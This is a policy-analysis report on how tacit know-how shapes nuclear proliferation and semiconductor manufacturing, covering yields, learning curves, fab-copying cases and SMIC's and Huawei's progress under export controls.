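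Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that MacKenzie and Spinardi pay too much attention to designers. Weapons know-how is spread across many specialties, including materials science, engineering and manufacturing, and knowing how to coordinate them is itself tacit. He also argues that the know-how survived the end of US nuclear testing in 1992. Practice changed, and staff developed new expertise in maintaining old weapons without exploding them.

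His point about coordination suggests that a lost capability would be harder to rebuild, because a country would have to restore working relationships as well as individual skills. His point about changing practice suggests that the capability is less likely to be lost in the first place, at least while a government keeps funding the institutions. The laboratories have an interest in this view, since their funding depends on the belief that they can still vouch for the weapons. Without full tests, nobody can check directly whether the new expertise is as good as the old, and the staff were also confident during the earlier pause.

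If institutions can keep know-how alive in a new form, uninventing nuclear weapons would require dismantling those institutions. Ritchie (2023) proposes roughly this in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describing lasting disarmament as unmaking a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for. The erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part of that process.

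### Why so many countries managed anyway

Dennis reviewed much of the same history and concluded, more modestly, that missing know-how slows a programme but seldom stops it. He thinks a country with money, time, a civilian nuclear industry and a strong desire for the bomb will be difficult to stop, and cites North Korea.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the State Department, doubts that controls on technology still buy much time. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of gas centrifuges in twenty countries. He concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or parts subject to export controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". (He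 did not mean that the other six had failed.)

Kemp argues that the technology stayed the same while states became more skilled. Centrifuges required the best engineering and manufacturing tools of the 1950s, but ordinary industry later exceeded those requirements. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

Tacit knowledge still mattered in Kemp's history, since engineers in those countries had to develop a feel for their machines. But they could do so with few resources, because they began with general skills their predecessors had lacked and because a simple machine was good enough. Pakistan started much more slowly with the more complicated design it had stolen.

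Centrifuges make the material for a bomb, not the bomb, so Kemp's count does not measure how hard it is to design a weapon. The United States tested that in the 1960s with the Nth Country Experiment. A few young physicists with no weapons experience used public information to produce a credible bomb design in under three years, though nobody built it. This fits the rest of the record, in which the theory of the bomb was easier than the engineering.

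### Pakistan, Libya and the management of scientists

Pakistan and Libya both received substantial help, but only Pakistan built a bomb. According to news reports that Dennis cites, the bomb design from China came with enough enriched uranium for two weapons. He judges that even this did little to speed up the programme, but Pakistani engineers were able to learn what the design left out. Pakistan had its own enrichment programme and a large group of scientists who had worked on the problem for years.

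Libya tried to buy a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, which the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan apparently promised to supply. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the system, and notes that the country had a history of buying advanced weapons its armed forces could not operate. Even if all the equipment had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill. It gave up the programme in 2003.

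Iraq falls between them. From the mid-1970s it spent heavily, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies. It still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended the programme in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this to a shortage of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Buying ready-made machines saved Iraq some work, but its engineers needed time to learn to use them and had to develop other technology themselves.

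The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in his 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, attributes these outcomes mainly to management rather than to how much each country's engineers knew. In his account, programmes do well when political leaders give scientists and engineers enough independence to work as professionals, and badly when leaders interfere, demand quick results or promote people for loyalty. Hymans has pointed out that successful programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about seventeen, even though much of the technology had become easier to get.

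Export controls may account for some of that slowdown, and later programmes also tended to be in poorer countries that had to work in secret. But Kemp, who thinks the technical barrier has gone, agrees that running a research programme is still hard. He says that their own political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that controls on technology can make such weaknesses worse.

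Bad management and missing know-how are difficult to tell apart from outside, because both lead to repeated failures and long delays. Each also makes the other worse. Engineers learn from failure only if they can report it honestly, so a badly run programme may work on a problem for ten years and learn much less than a well-run one would in the same time.

### What Iran lost

Iran is a recent test because Israel attacked people as well as buildings. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) cites reports that Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Washington and Tehran reached a deal to halt it in June (AFP, *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war*, 2026).

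The number of scientists killed in the second war is unclear. Yicai's *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026) reported that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said in a July speech that Israel had killed 20 Iranian nuclear experts over the past year. That is close to the totals already reported for June 2025, so it does not show how many died in 2026. *National Elites Day* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, commemorates scientists from both wars, some for their work on nuclear technology.

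*Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, makes the most detailed case that Iran suffered lasting damage. The institute identified 19 people who died in the 2025 war. Eleven were on the Israeli military's published list of senior nuclear scientists. Their average age was 60. Nine had worked on the organised weapons programme that Iran ran until about 2003, and six had been senior managers in the organisation that succeeded it. The institute found no link to either for the other eight, one of whom was a scientist's wife.

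The institute argues that Iran lost management experience as well as technical skill, because probably only a few people in such a secretive programme knew how all the parts fitted together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive and threatened other scientists with death if they worked on weapons. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise judges that the unwritten expertise is difficult to replace and that the scientists' deaths could lengthen the time Iran needs to build a weapon.

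Agahi, writing for an arms-control organisation, argues that killing scientists may slow the work but does not erase what they have taught others. She also notes that Iran's parliament reacted to the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, in November 2020 by passing a law requiring higher enrichment and more advanced centrifuges. Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026) goes further, claiming that Iran's expertise is now part of its institutions and that force cannot remove it.

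Iranian officials have differed on how easily the dead scientists could be replaced. One said hundreds of others could take their place. But the president of a university that lost five scientists said they had been key players and filling the gap would take time. This is perhaps the most believable statement from either side, since he had an obvious reason to play down the loss.

The institute's own evidence supports both views. Ten of the eleven senior scientists held university posts, and at least two supervised dozens of theses, so they had passed on some of what they knew. Records of meetings in 2003 show the programme's leaders planning to document past work and keep their best staff, which suggests they understood the risk of losing know-how and tried to reduce it. But teaching students physics does not give them experience of running a weapons programme, and Iran had not run one at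 full scale for more than twenty years.

Israeli assessments from 2026 also describe Iran's nuclear programme as delayed rather than ended. Former senior intelligence and security officials said in Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026) that Iran still had enriched uranium, advanced centrifuges and the expertise to rebuild. In November the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai told Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that the strikes had delayed the programme significantly but that Iran kept the resources to restore it.

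The attacks removed buildings, equipment and people at the same time, so none of this shows how long the loss of the scientists alone would delay a bomb. Iran may also hold enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). If so, it has already done much of the slowest work. The CSIS analysts regard rebuilding as a political decision, so a long pause would not prove that Iran had lost the knowledge to do it.

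### What carries over to chips and AI models

The nuclear cases suggest that a rival with complete drawings of a lithography machine would still have to repeat much of the original engineering, and would need far more people than one would guess from the drawings. Sims's point about coordination applies especially to a machine whose parts come from thousands of companies. A country's ability to manage its engineers may matter as much as what they know at the start. Libya's failure is therefore a poor guide to China, which has a large electronics industry and many experienced engineers.

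Fissile material is the greatest difference. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and design skill cannot replace it. Producing it requires very large plants, and 45,000 people worked on building the wartime American reactors at Hanford. Governments can therefore control the material separately from the know-how, and MacKenzie and Spinardi call this control the key component of nonproliferation. The need for fissile material explains much of the historical delay in developing nuclear weapons.

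Chipmaking has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Silicon is common, and the scarce things are machines, parts and refined chemicals, which another country can in principle learn to make. A country that did so would face no second barrier, so a chip chokepoint depends more on know-how than nuclear controls do. AI training is a little closer to the nuclear case, because a developer cannot train a frontier model without a great many chips, however skilled its staff. But chips are commercial goods, bought and sold in large numbers, and inspectors do not account for them as they do for enriched uranium.

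Kemp's argument also applies less well to chips. A centrifuge from the 1960s still enriches uranium, and a bomb like the first one would still destroy a city, so followers could catch up with a fixed threshold. In chips and AI the threshold keeps moving, so a follower that masters the chipmaking of fifteen years ago has a useful industry but is not at the frontier. A fab also has to produce working chips in huge numbers at a bearable cost, whereas a government may be satisfied with a few bombs at almost any price.

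The leaders are also unlikely to forget what they know. The United States lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because nobody had made it for years, while TSMC and ASML use their skills every day. Uninvention is a greater danger for a country that has stopped making advanced chips and later wants to start again.

Model weights fit the nuclear comparison worst, because the copied file is the finished product, whereas someone who steals a weapon's blueprints must still build the weapon. Knowing how to train a model is more like a weapons designer's judgment, since it comes partly from seeing predictions fail. Weapons designers had few chances to test their predictions, because each test was expensive and politically sensitive. An AI developer can run small experiments every day, so a newcomer with enough chips should gain experience much faster than a young weapons designer could.

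## How a chip factory learns to make working chips

A fab has far more chances to learn from failure than a weapons laboratory, because it tests every chip it makes. Irwin and Klenow (1994) write in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that a manufacturer starting on a new memory chip may have to discard as much as 90 percent of its output, and that this share can fall below 10 percent with experience. The share of chips on a wafer that work, called the yield, largely determines what each good chip costs, because the fab pays to process the whole wafer however many chips work.

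### Why the right machines are not enough

The analyst Doug O'Laughlin told Schneider, in *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, that making a chip takes a thousand steps and a manufacturer has to get them all right. Small failure rates compound over so many steps. If each step ruined one chip in a thousand, only 37 percent would survive. For 90 percent to survive, each step could ruin only about one chip in ten thousand.

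The machines' suppliers provide starting settings, but the steps affect one another. A layer that is slightly too thick may cause no trouble until another machine etches it weeks later. So a new fab has to find settings that work together on its own machines and for its own products.

Engineers increase the share of working chips by repeating a cycle of testing and adjustment. They inspect wafers between steps, test the finished chips and map where the bad ones are. Bad chips scattered at random suggest stray particles, while a ring of them near the edge suggests that a machine is processing the edge differently from the centre. To identify the machine, engineers compare wafers that went through different machines. They then change a setting for part of a batch, check whether more chips work and run more wafers. A wafer can spend two or three months in the factory, so engineers may wait that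 long for the final result of a change, although they can test parts of the process sooner on shorter runs.

Much of the tacit knowledge is probably in the diagnosis. Someone who has seen a particular pattern before may know which few of the thousand steps to check first, while a newcomer with the same map has to check many more.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes gains in yield to deliberate work on raising yields and cutting costs, not to production volume alone. But engineers need wafers to work on, and TSMC says defects fall faster when a fab makes more wafers and a wider variety of products, because problems show up sooner (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*).

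### Why large chips suffer most

A simple formula describes the losses from random defects:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area, so A × D is the average number of fatal defects per chip. If defects land at random, exp(−A × D) is the chance that a chip has none.

| Chip | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² | 1 defect per cm² |
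|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| AI chip, 8 cm² | 45% | 2% | 0.03% |

A fab with 0.5 defects per square centimetre could still sell phone chips, but it would throw away nearly all of its large AI chips. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, measures about 8 square centimetres and that 72 fit on a wafer. A fab with 0.1 defects per square centimetre would, by the formula, get about 32 flawless H100s from each wafer, and a fab with 0.5 would get about one. The second fab would have to process about 25 times as many wafers to match the first fab's output. That is especially hard for a country that cannot buy more machines, so missing know-how and export controls each make the other more damaging.

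Outsiders can rarely tell how large the penalty is, because fabs seldom publish their defect densities. The Cerebras comparison uses 0.1 defects per square centimetre. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for estimating chip costs, uses 0.5 and describes it as a good figure for a mature process.

The simple formula is also too pessimistic about large chips, because real defects tend to cluster, and two defects on the same chip ruin only one chip. Graening and colleagues instead use Y = (1 + A × D/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α at 2 and 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the predicted yield for an 8 cm² chip is 11 percent, compared with 2 percent under the simple formula. Neither formula accounts for a badly chosen process setting, which can ruin small chips as easily as large ones. Such faults can cause much of the loss when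 a fab first starts a process.

### Spare circuits and smaller chips

An AI chip contains many copies of the same small processing core, so if a defect hits one core, the manufacturer can switch it off and still sell the chip. In the Cerebras comparison, a wafer of H100s has about 59 defects. Even if each defect disabled a different core, the chips would lose less than 1 percent of their total area.

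Cerebras, an American company, relies on this to make a single chip from almost an entire wafer. By the simple formula, practically none of these chips would be flawless. But the cores are so small that the 46 defects expected on each chip disable only about 2 square millimetres. Cores occupy only about half of the chip, however, and the memory and wiring need other kinds of spare circuit. Designers in any country can plan for spares, which helps a follower with a poor process. Spares also make reported yields hard to compare, since one company may count a partly disabled chip as good and another may not.

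A designer can also split a large chip into several small ones, called chiplets, and join them in one package. Graening and colleagues compared several ways to divide an 8 cm² chip at the 3 nm node, a recent generation of chipmaking, and found that nine chiplets of 0.88 cm² each were the cheapest. By the simple formula, 64 percent of these chiplets would work at 0.5 defects per square centimetre. Splitting the chip helps because the manufacturer can test each chiplet and assemble only the good ones. If it assembled nine untested chiplets, the chance that all of them worked would be only 2 percent.

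Chiplets require more testing and assembly, which need their own know-how. With one advanced method of joining chips, even a tiny particle can spoil the connections over a wide area. A country that is weak at making chips might still be good at packaging them. O'Laughlin told Schneider in 2022 that packaging was probably where China had an advantage over the United States.

### The learning curve

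Economists measure the effect of experience with a learning curve:

cost = c₁ × Q^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is the total number of units made so far, and b measures how quickly the cost per unit falls. A learning rate of 20 percent means that each doubling of Q cuts the cost per unit by 20 percent, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. After five doublings, a company has made 32 times as many units, and its cost per unit has fallen to 0.8⁵, or about a third, of what it was.

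The curve helps newcomers at first, because going from 1,000 wafers to 2,000 cuts the cost by the same percentage as going from 100,000 to 200,000 and takes far less time. But a newcomer starts with high costs and, in an open market, has to compete with companies whose costs have already fallen a long way. Export controls can ease this problem for a Chinese fab by removing its foreign competitors.

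People in the industry used to say that chip costs fell by 28 percent with each doubling of total output. Irwin and Klenow traced the figure to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 government study that had compared only prices with total output. Prices are a poor measure of learning because they also fall when more companies enter a market.

### What memory-chip makers learned from each other

Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, using quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, across seven generations of chip. They had no figures for production costs, so they estimated costs from prices and market shares, with an economic model of how the companies competed.

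Costs fell by an average of 20 percent with each doubling of experience. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another company making one more. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single company, so a company learned more in total from others' production than from its own. Learning also passed between companies in different countries as readily as between companies in the same country. Irwin and Klenow found no sign that Japanese companies learned faster than everyone else, although many Americans believed this at the time.

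When the analysis included a general time trend, the average learning rate stayed at about 18 percent, but the estimate fell to 1 percent for one generation and rose to 32 percent for another. Experience accumulates over time, so learning is difficult to separate from other gradual improvements. The average is more trustworthy than any individual estimate.

Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of memory chip helped substantially with the next in only two of seven cases. During one change of generation, seven companies successfully entered the market without having made DRAM before, while five others left. If each generation is close to a fresh start, a follower has repeated chances to catch up.

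Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, a different type of memory chip. He agreed that companies learned mostly from their own production but also from rivals, whether domestic or foreign. Unlike the earlier evidence, however, he found that learning carried over widely from one generation to the next.

TSMC's recent record also suggests that experience carries over. Its 2 nm process uses a new kind of transistor, yet Tom's Hardware reported that its defect density two quarters before mass production was lower than that of the three previous nodes at the same stage. In April 2026, TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reported TSMC's statement that yields were improving faster than they had at 3 nm. It also reported that five 2 nm fabs would begin increasing production that year. TSMC has an interest in reassuring customers, but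 its history makes the claim plausible. If the claim is right, a follower that skips older nodes to reach the frontier sooner will miss experience it needs.

### Newer estimates for contract chipmakers

Memory chips are fairly standard products, whereas AI chips are made by contract chipmakers (foundries) such as TSMC. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) studied foundries using 17,089 survey responses from their customers between 2004 and 2019. The responses gave each order's price, quantity and technical features, and the country where the foundry was located.

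The estimated learning rate depended heavily on which experience counted. It was 4.5 percent assuming a foundry could learn about a product only by making that product. It rose to 12.4 percent assuming experience with one technology could also help with another, and to 22.3 percent assuming foundries could also learn from production abroad. In this last version, a foundry learned about seven times as much from its own output of a given technology as from the same amount of output in another country.

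The evidence for learning across borders comes mainly from prices. When Chinese foundries began offering the 90 nm node, they charged less than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries that had started earlier, which suggests they had skipped part of the learning curve. Goldberg and colleagues accounted for differences in wages and for subsidies that stayed constant. They could not rule out extra Chinese subsidies in the early years, but foundries in other follower countries also started at lower prices than the leaders had.

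A high yield on an old process is weak evidence that a country can make the most advanced chips. Between 2005 and 2008, every order from China for which customers reported a yield was in the survey's top band, above 75 percent, compared with 89 percent of orders from Taiwan. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that this is because China mostly made older chips.

### Shared learning and durable chokepoints

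A newcomer's cost disadvantage depends heavily on how much it learns from other companies' production. Suppose a leader has made 32 times as many chips as a newcomer, and costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of experience. If companies learn only from their own production, the newcomer's costs are about three times the leader's. If each chip the leader makes teaches the newcomer a third as much as a chip the newcomer makes itself, as in the memory-chip study, the newcomer's costs are about 40 percent higher than the leader's. With the foundry study's figure of one-seventh, they are about 75 percent higher.

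Learning that stays within a company strengthens a chokepoint, because a rival can get it only by making large numbers of chips itself. In that case, controls on machines limit both how many chips a rival makes this year and how much experience it has later. If the learning spreads to other companies, the chokepoint weakens, because the leader's production helps its rivals catch up.

How far learning spreads depends partly on policy. Goldberg and colleagues could not identify how it crossed borders, but they suggest several routes:

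- Customers that order from foundries in several countries may pass on what they learn.
- A company such as ASML may improve a machine with one foundry's help and then sell it to others.
- Foundries license technology, work with foreign partners and hire engineers from abroad.

Governments can close some of these routes. The cross-border estimate also includes improvements in equipment, so part of what looks like shared know-how may be better machines that export controls now keep out of China. The data end in 2019, before the United States greatly expanded its controls in October 2022, so they probably overstate how much Chinese foundries can learn from foreign production today. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. But China has already received a great deal of that technology, and cutting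 off the supply does not take away what its engineers have learned.

### Copying what nobody can explain

Learning does not always pass easily between factories owned by the same company. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only where they developed it, and is effectively lost when the company moves the process elsewhere.

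In the 1980s and early 1990s, Intel's factories changed a process as they adopted it, perhaps by choosing a newer machine or keeping a method they already used. Each change seemed sensible, but yields then differed between factories, and each factory had to repeat much of the same learning. For one generation of chips, a new factory needed about a year to match the original factory's yields.

Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly!, under which its factories would have the same equipment and recipe, and even the same paint, floor tiles and air conditioning. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk published by a Stanford University entrepreneurship programme, former chief executive Craig Barrett recalls announcing the policy at a meeting of 21 people. When someone asked whether they could vote on it, he agreed but gave himself 22 votes. Barrett says the policy drove many of his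 staff "nuts" because they wanted to adjust the process to suit their own factory.

Engineers copied details as small as a pipe's diameter and number of bends. They could make an exception only if copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. If a measurement in the new factory differed from the original, they had to find the cause and could not adjust another setting to compensate.

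Intel took these precautions because it did not know which details mattered. Air pressure and the temperature of rinsing water had once seemed unimportant but had begun to affect the chips. In one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. The scientists who tried to build a TEA laser from a circuit diagram had a similar problem with the length of a wire. But Intel had a working factory to copy, so an engineer could install a hose of the right length without knowing why it mattered.

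Under the new policy, new factories matched the original's yields from their first wafers. When a subtle fault appeared, engineers had only a few differences between the factories to investigate, and within a week they traced it to a typing error in a recipe. Engineers from the different factories also contributed to these results by working in joint teams and inspecting each other's production lines. Some of what Intel copied, such as the paint, probably made no difference, but the company found it cheaper to copy everything than to work out what it could safely leave out.

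Intel did not use the policy to develop new processes, which requires engineers to experiment, so a follower that copied a fab perfectly would not learn how to create the next node. The policy also requires access to a working factory, which a rival with only Intel's written recipe would not have.

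## Attempts to copy chip factories, failed and successful

To copy an advanced fab, a company needs money, machines, a working process, customers and people who have done the job before. A project that failed with everything except the experienced people would be good evidence that tacit knowledge protects the leaders, but most of the failed projects lacked at least one of the other requirements.

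### Factories that never made chips

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) had more experience than almost any other new Chinese chipmaker. It started in 2017 with plans to invest 128 billion yuan (more than $18 billion) to make chips at 14 nm and then 7 nm. In 2019 it hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research and development at TSMC, as chief executive, and it recruited dozens of other TSMC veterans. It also bought an immersion lithography machine from ASML.

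HSMC lacked money. Its founders had no background in chipmaking, and the private investor that owned 90 percent of the company had not paid for its shares. Weeks after the lithography machine arrived, HSMC pledged it to a bank as security for a loan. The district government warned in July 2020 that the project might stall, took it over that November, and dismissed the staff early in 2021. Chinese news reports alleged that one founder had used a false identity. HSMC never made a chip, so its engineers had no chance to show whether their experience was enough.

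GlobalFoundries, a large American contract chipmaker, agreed in 2017 to build a $10 billion fab with the city of Chengdu. It planned to transfer an older process from its Singapore factory and then a 22 nm process from Dresden. It owned both processes and employed the people who ran them. But the company was losing money and demand looked weak, so the partners dropped the first phase in 2018. The building stood almost empty until GlobalFoundries closed the site in 2020.

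Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, got further. It spent heavily on a factory for DRAM memory chips and paid UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop the process. UMC had hired engineers from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American memory company. In October 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the project stopped within months. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to receiving a stolen Micron trade secret and paid a $60 million fine, but a US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024 for lack of proof.

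Jinhua lost know-how along with its machines. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that before October 2022, toolmakers trained Chinese customers, helped them plan their factories and fixed problems on their production lines. Industry sources told CSIS that some toolmakers also did research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. A fab that loses this support has idle machines and no toolmaker staff to consult about them.

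Like Jinhua, the Chinese memory company CXMT started in 2016 with state money and the same product, but it kept its access to American tools and began production in 2019. The ban therefore explains most of Jinhua's failure, though the two companies also had different sources of technology. The ban's effects do not seem to have been permanent, since the research group Epoch AI lists Jinhua among the Chinese companies likely to have meaningful capacity in advanced memory by 2030.

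### Experienced companies that fell behind

Intel had plenty of money, its choice of machines and some of the most experienced process engineers in the world, but it brought its 10 nm process into volume production in 2019, about three years late. Intel's managers later said they had been too ambitious in trying to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, with several new techniques at once and without EUV machines, which were not yet ready.

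Intel's delay shows that experience with one node does not guarantee success with the next. It doesn't show that Intel lacked tacit knowledge that someone else had, because nobody had developed a process like this before, just as nobody had built an atomic bomb when Los Alamos began work in 1943.

GlobalFoundries gave up its own 7 nm process in August 2018. It had acquired IBM's chip business, including engineers and patents, three years earlier, and had begun installing EUV machines. The company said the process was on track but that it could not find enough customers to repay the billions of dollars needed for full production. That explanation reflects well on its engineers, but it is believable, since TSMC had most of the large customers. The decision left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the frontier, so high costs narrowed the chokepoint without government action.

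### Copying with the owner's help

GlobalFoundries had also struggled one generation earlier, while developing its own 14 nm process, and in 2014 it decided to license Samsung's instead. The two companies matched their materials, recipes and tools, much as Intel did between its own factories. GlobalFoundries was producing chips in volume in New York state by early 2016, about a year after Samsung.

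This is about as close as the industry comes to a controlled comparison, because the company, the building and most of the engineers stayed the same while GlobalFoundries gained access to a working process and to people who understood it. But the licence provided explicit recipes as well as advice, and nobody knows how long GlobalFoundries would have needed on its own. The case shows that an experienced chipmaker can adopt a rival's process quickly if the rival cooperates.

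TSMC's first fab in Arizona involved a transfer within a single company. TSMC announced the project in 2020 and planned to begin production in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed this to 2025 and said there were too few workers experienced in installing equipment in such an advanced factory. TSMC sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Local unions objected and disputed that American workers were the problem. Hundreds of newly hired American engineers had also gone to Taiwan to train in fabs there for a year or more.

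TSMC's Arizona fab began production in late 2024, and that October the head of the company's American business said its yields were about four percentage points higher than those of comparable fabs in Taiwan. Dan Kim, formerly chief economist of the US office that subsidised the fab, said in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that it had a rough start but was now making 4 nm chips at competitive yields. TSMC and Kim both have reasons to present the project as a success, but large customers continued to place orders there.

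The know-how therefore moved to Arizona, after perhaps a year's delay and with hundreds of people travelling in each direction. Construction caused some of the delay. TSMC had also been refining the process in Taiwan for over four years before bringing it to Arizona. Suppliers have been harder to move than the process. Kim recalled Taiwanese suppliers telling him to come back when there was a third fab, because until then it made more sense to export from Taiwan.

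Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is attempting the more difficult task of going straight to 2 nm, although no Japanese company was making logic chips near the frontier. It has large government subsidies, an EUV machine and a licence for a process that IBM developed. It sent about 150 engineers to work alongside IBM's researchers in Albany, New York, and in July 2025 it announced that its pilot line in Hokkaido had produced working 2 nm transistors.

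A working transistor is little evidence of good yield, however. IBM can teach Rapidus how the process works, but it gave up its own fabs in 2015 and has no recent experience of making chips by the million. Rapidus plans to begin mass production in 2027. If its yields are then poor despite good machines and enough money, that will be better evidence for the importance of production experience than any of the failures so far.

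### What Liang Mong Song brought to SMIC

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has hired people from TSMC since its early years. TSMC sued it twice over trade secrets. The companies settled in 2005, and again in 2009 after a California jury found against SMIC, which agreed to pay $200 million and hand over some of its shares. Any know-how SMIC gained in this period was not enough to reach the frontier. In 2017 it was still struggling with 28 nm chips, which TSMC had been making since 2011.

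That October SMIC appointed Liang Mong Song as joint chief executive. Liang had been a senior research manager at TSMC before he moved to Samsung in 2011. Many people in the industry give him some of the credit for Samsung's 14 nm process, which GlobalFoundries later licensed. TSMC sued him too, and Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

SMIC began volume production of 14 nm chips in late 2019, about two years after Liang arrived. In a resignation letter that became public in December 2020, he wrote that he had led more than 2,000 engineers through five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years. He thought other companies would usually need ten years. He ended up staying at SMIC, which was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022.

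The timing suggests that Liang and the colleagues who followed him made a large difference. His own letter is poor evidence of this, since he was in a dispute with the board. SMIC also had much that HSMC lacked, including working fabs, thousands of engineers, government money and the help from toolmakers that CSIS describes. After 2020 it had Huawei as a customer too, because American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC.

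Chiang's career supports the same conclusion. He sat on SMIC's board before he joined HSMC, and he returned to SMIC as vice-chairman after leaving HSMC. An experienced leader seems to help an organisation a great deal if it can carry out his instructions, but very little if it cannot pay its builders.

### How far SMIC has got

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3, the third version of its 7 nm technology. It appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of the chip and compares it with one made on TSMC's N6 process. N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, and N6 has about 108 million.

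SMIC managed this without EUV machines, which the Dutch government stopped it from buying in 2019 under American pressure. It prints the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, most of them bought before 2022. Each extra pass adds cost and increases the risk of misaligned layers, so SMIC has probably had to acquire some know-how that TSMC never needed for N6.

TSMC began making N6 chips in 2020, so SMIC is about five years behind in transistor density. The lag in power efficiency is longer. Ahmad and Wagner report that one of Apple's small, low-power processor cores is 20 percent faster than Huawei's best core while using less than a quarter of the power, although Huawei's designs account for some of that difference.

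People who have examined N+3 differ mostly in emphasis. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* calls the improvement in density meaningful but finds the process much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A TechInsights analyst told Tom's Hardware that he expected SMIC to have significant trouble with yields. Ahmad and Wagner think a further version could match TSMC's 5 nm density but would take longer to develop than N+3 did and leave less room for error. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

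SMIC doesn't publish yields for its advanced chips, and most available figures are estimates or assumptions. Tom's Hardware reported that about four in five of the chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, fail to meet their targets. Some of those may still be usable in cheaper products. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, used a 30 percent yield as a generous assumption for Huawei and thought 10 percent was possible.

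Huawei's designs suggest that yield is a concern. Its leading AI chip last year, the Ascend 910C, contained two silicon dies of about 665 square millimetres each. This year's Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve its yield, because TSMC made many of the larger ones and Huawei now has to rely much more on SMIC.

SMIC may also be learning slowly. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC. Some of that time may be spent waiting for packaging or memory. But if wafers also move slowly through the fab, SMIC's engineers get fewer chances each year to see whether a change has worked.

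The know-how is now spreading within China. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its two newest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker. James called SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), but that may soon change. If the transfer goes as well as Samsung's did, sanctions against one company will achieve less.

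### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Huawei's history allows a rough comparison because its designers stayed the same while the factory changed. McGuire says that in 2019 Huawei had, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, made by TSMC. He says that after losing access to TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and that those were much worse than Nvidia's. TSMC had both better machines and more experience than the factory that replaced it, so the comparison cannot show how much each mattered.

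Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI converts both companies' output into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Using the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei raises this to only 6 percent.

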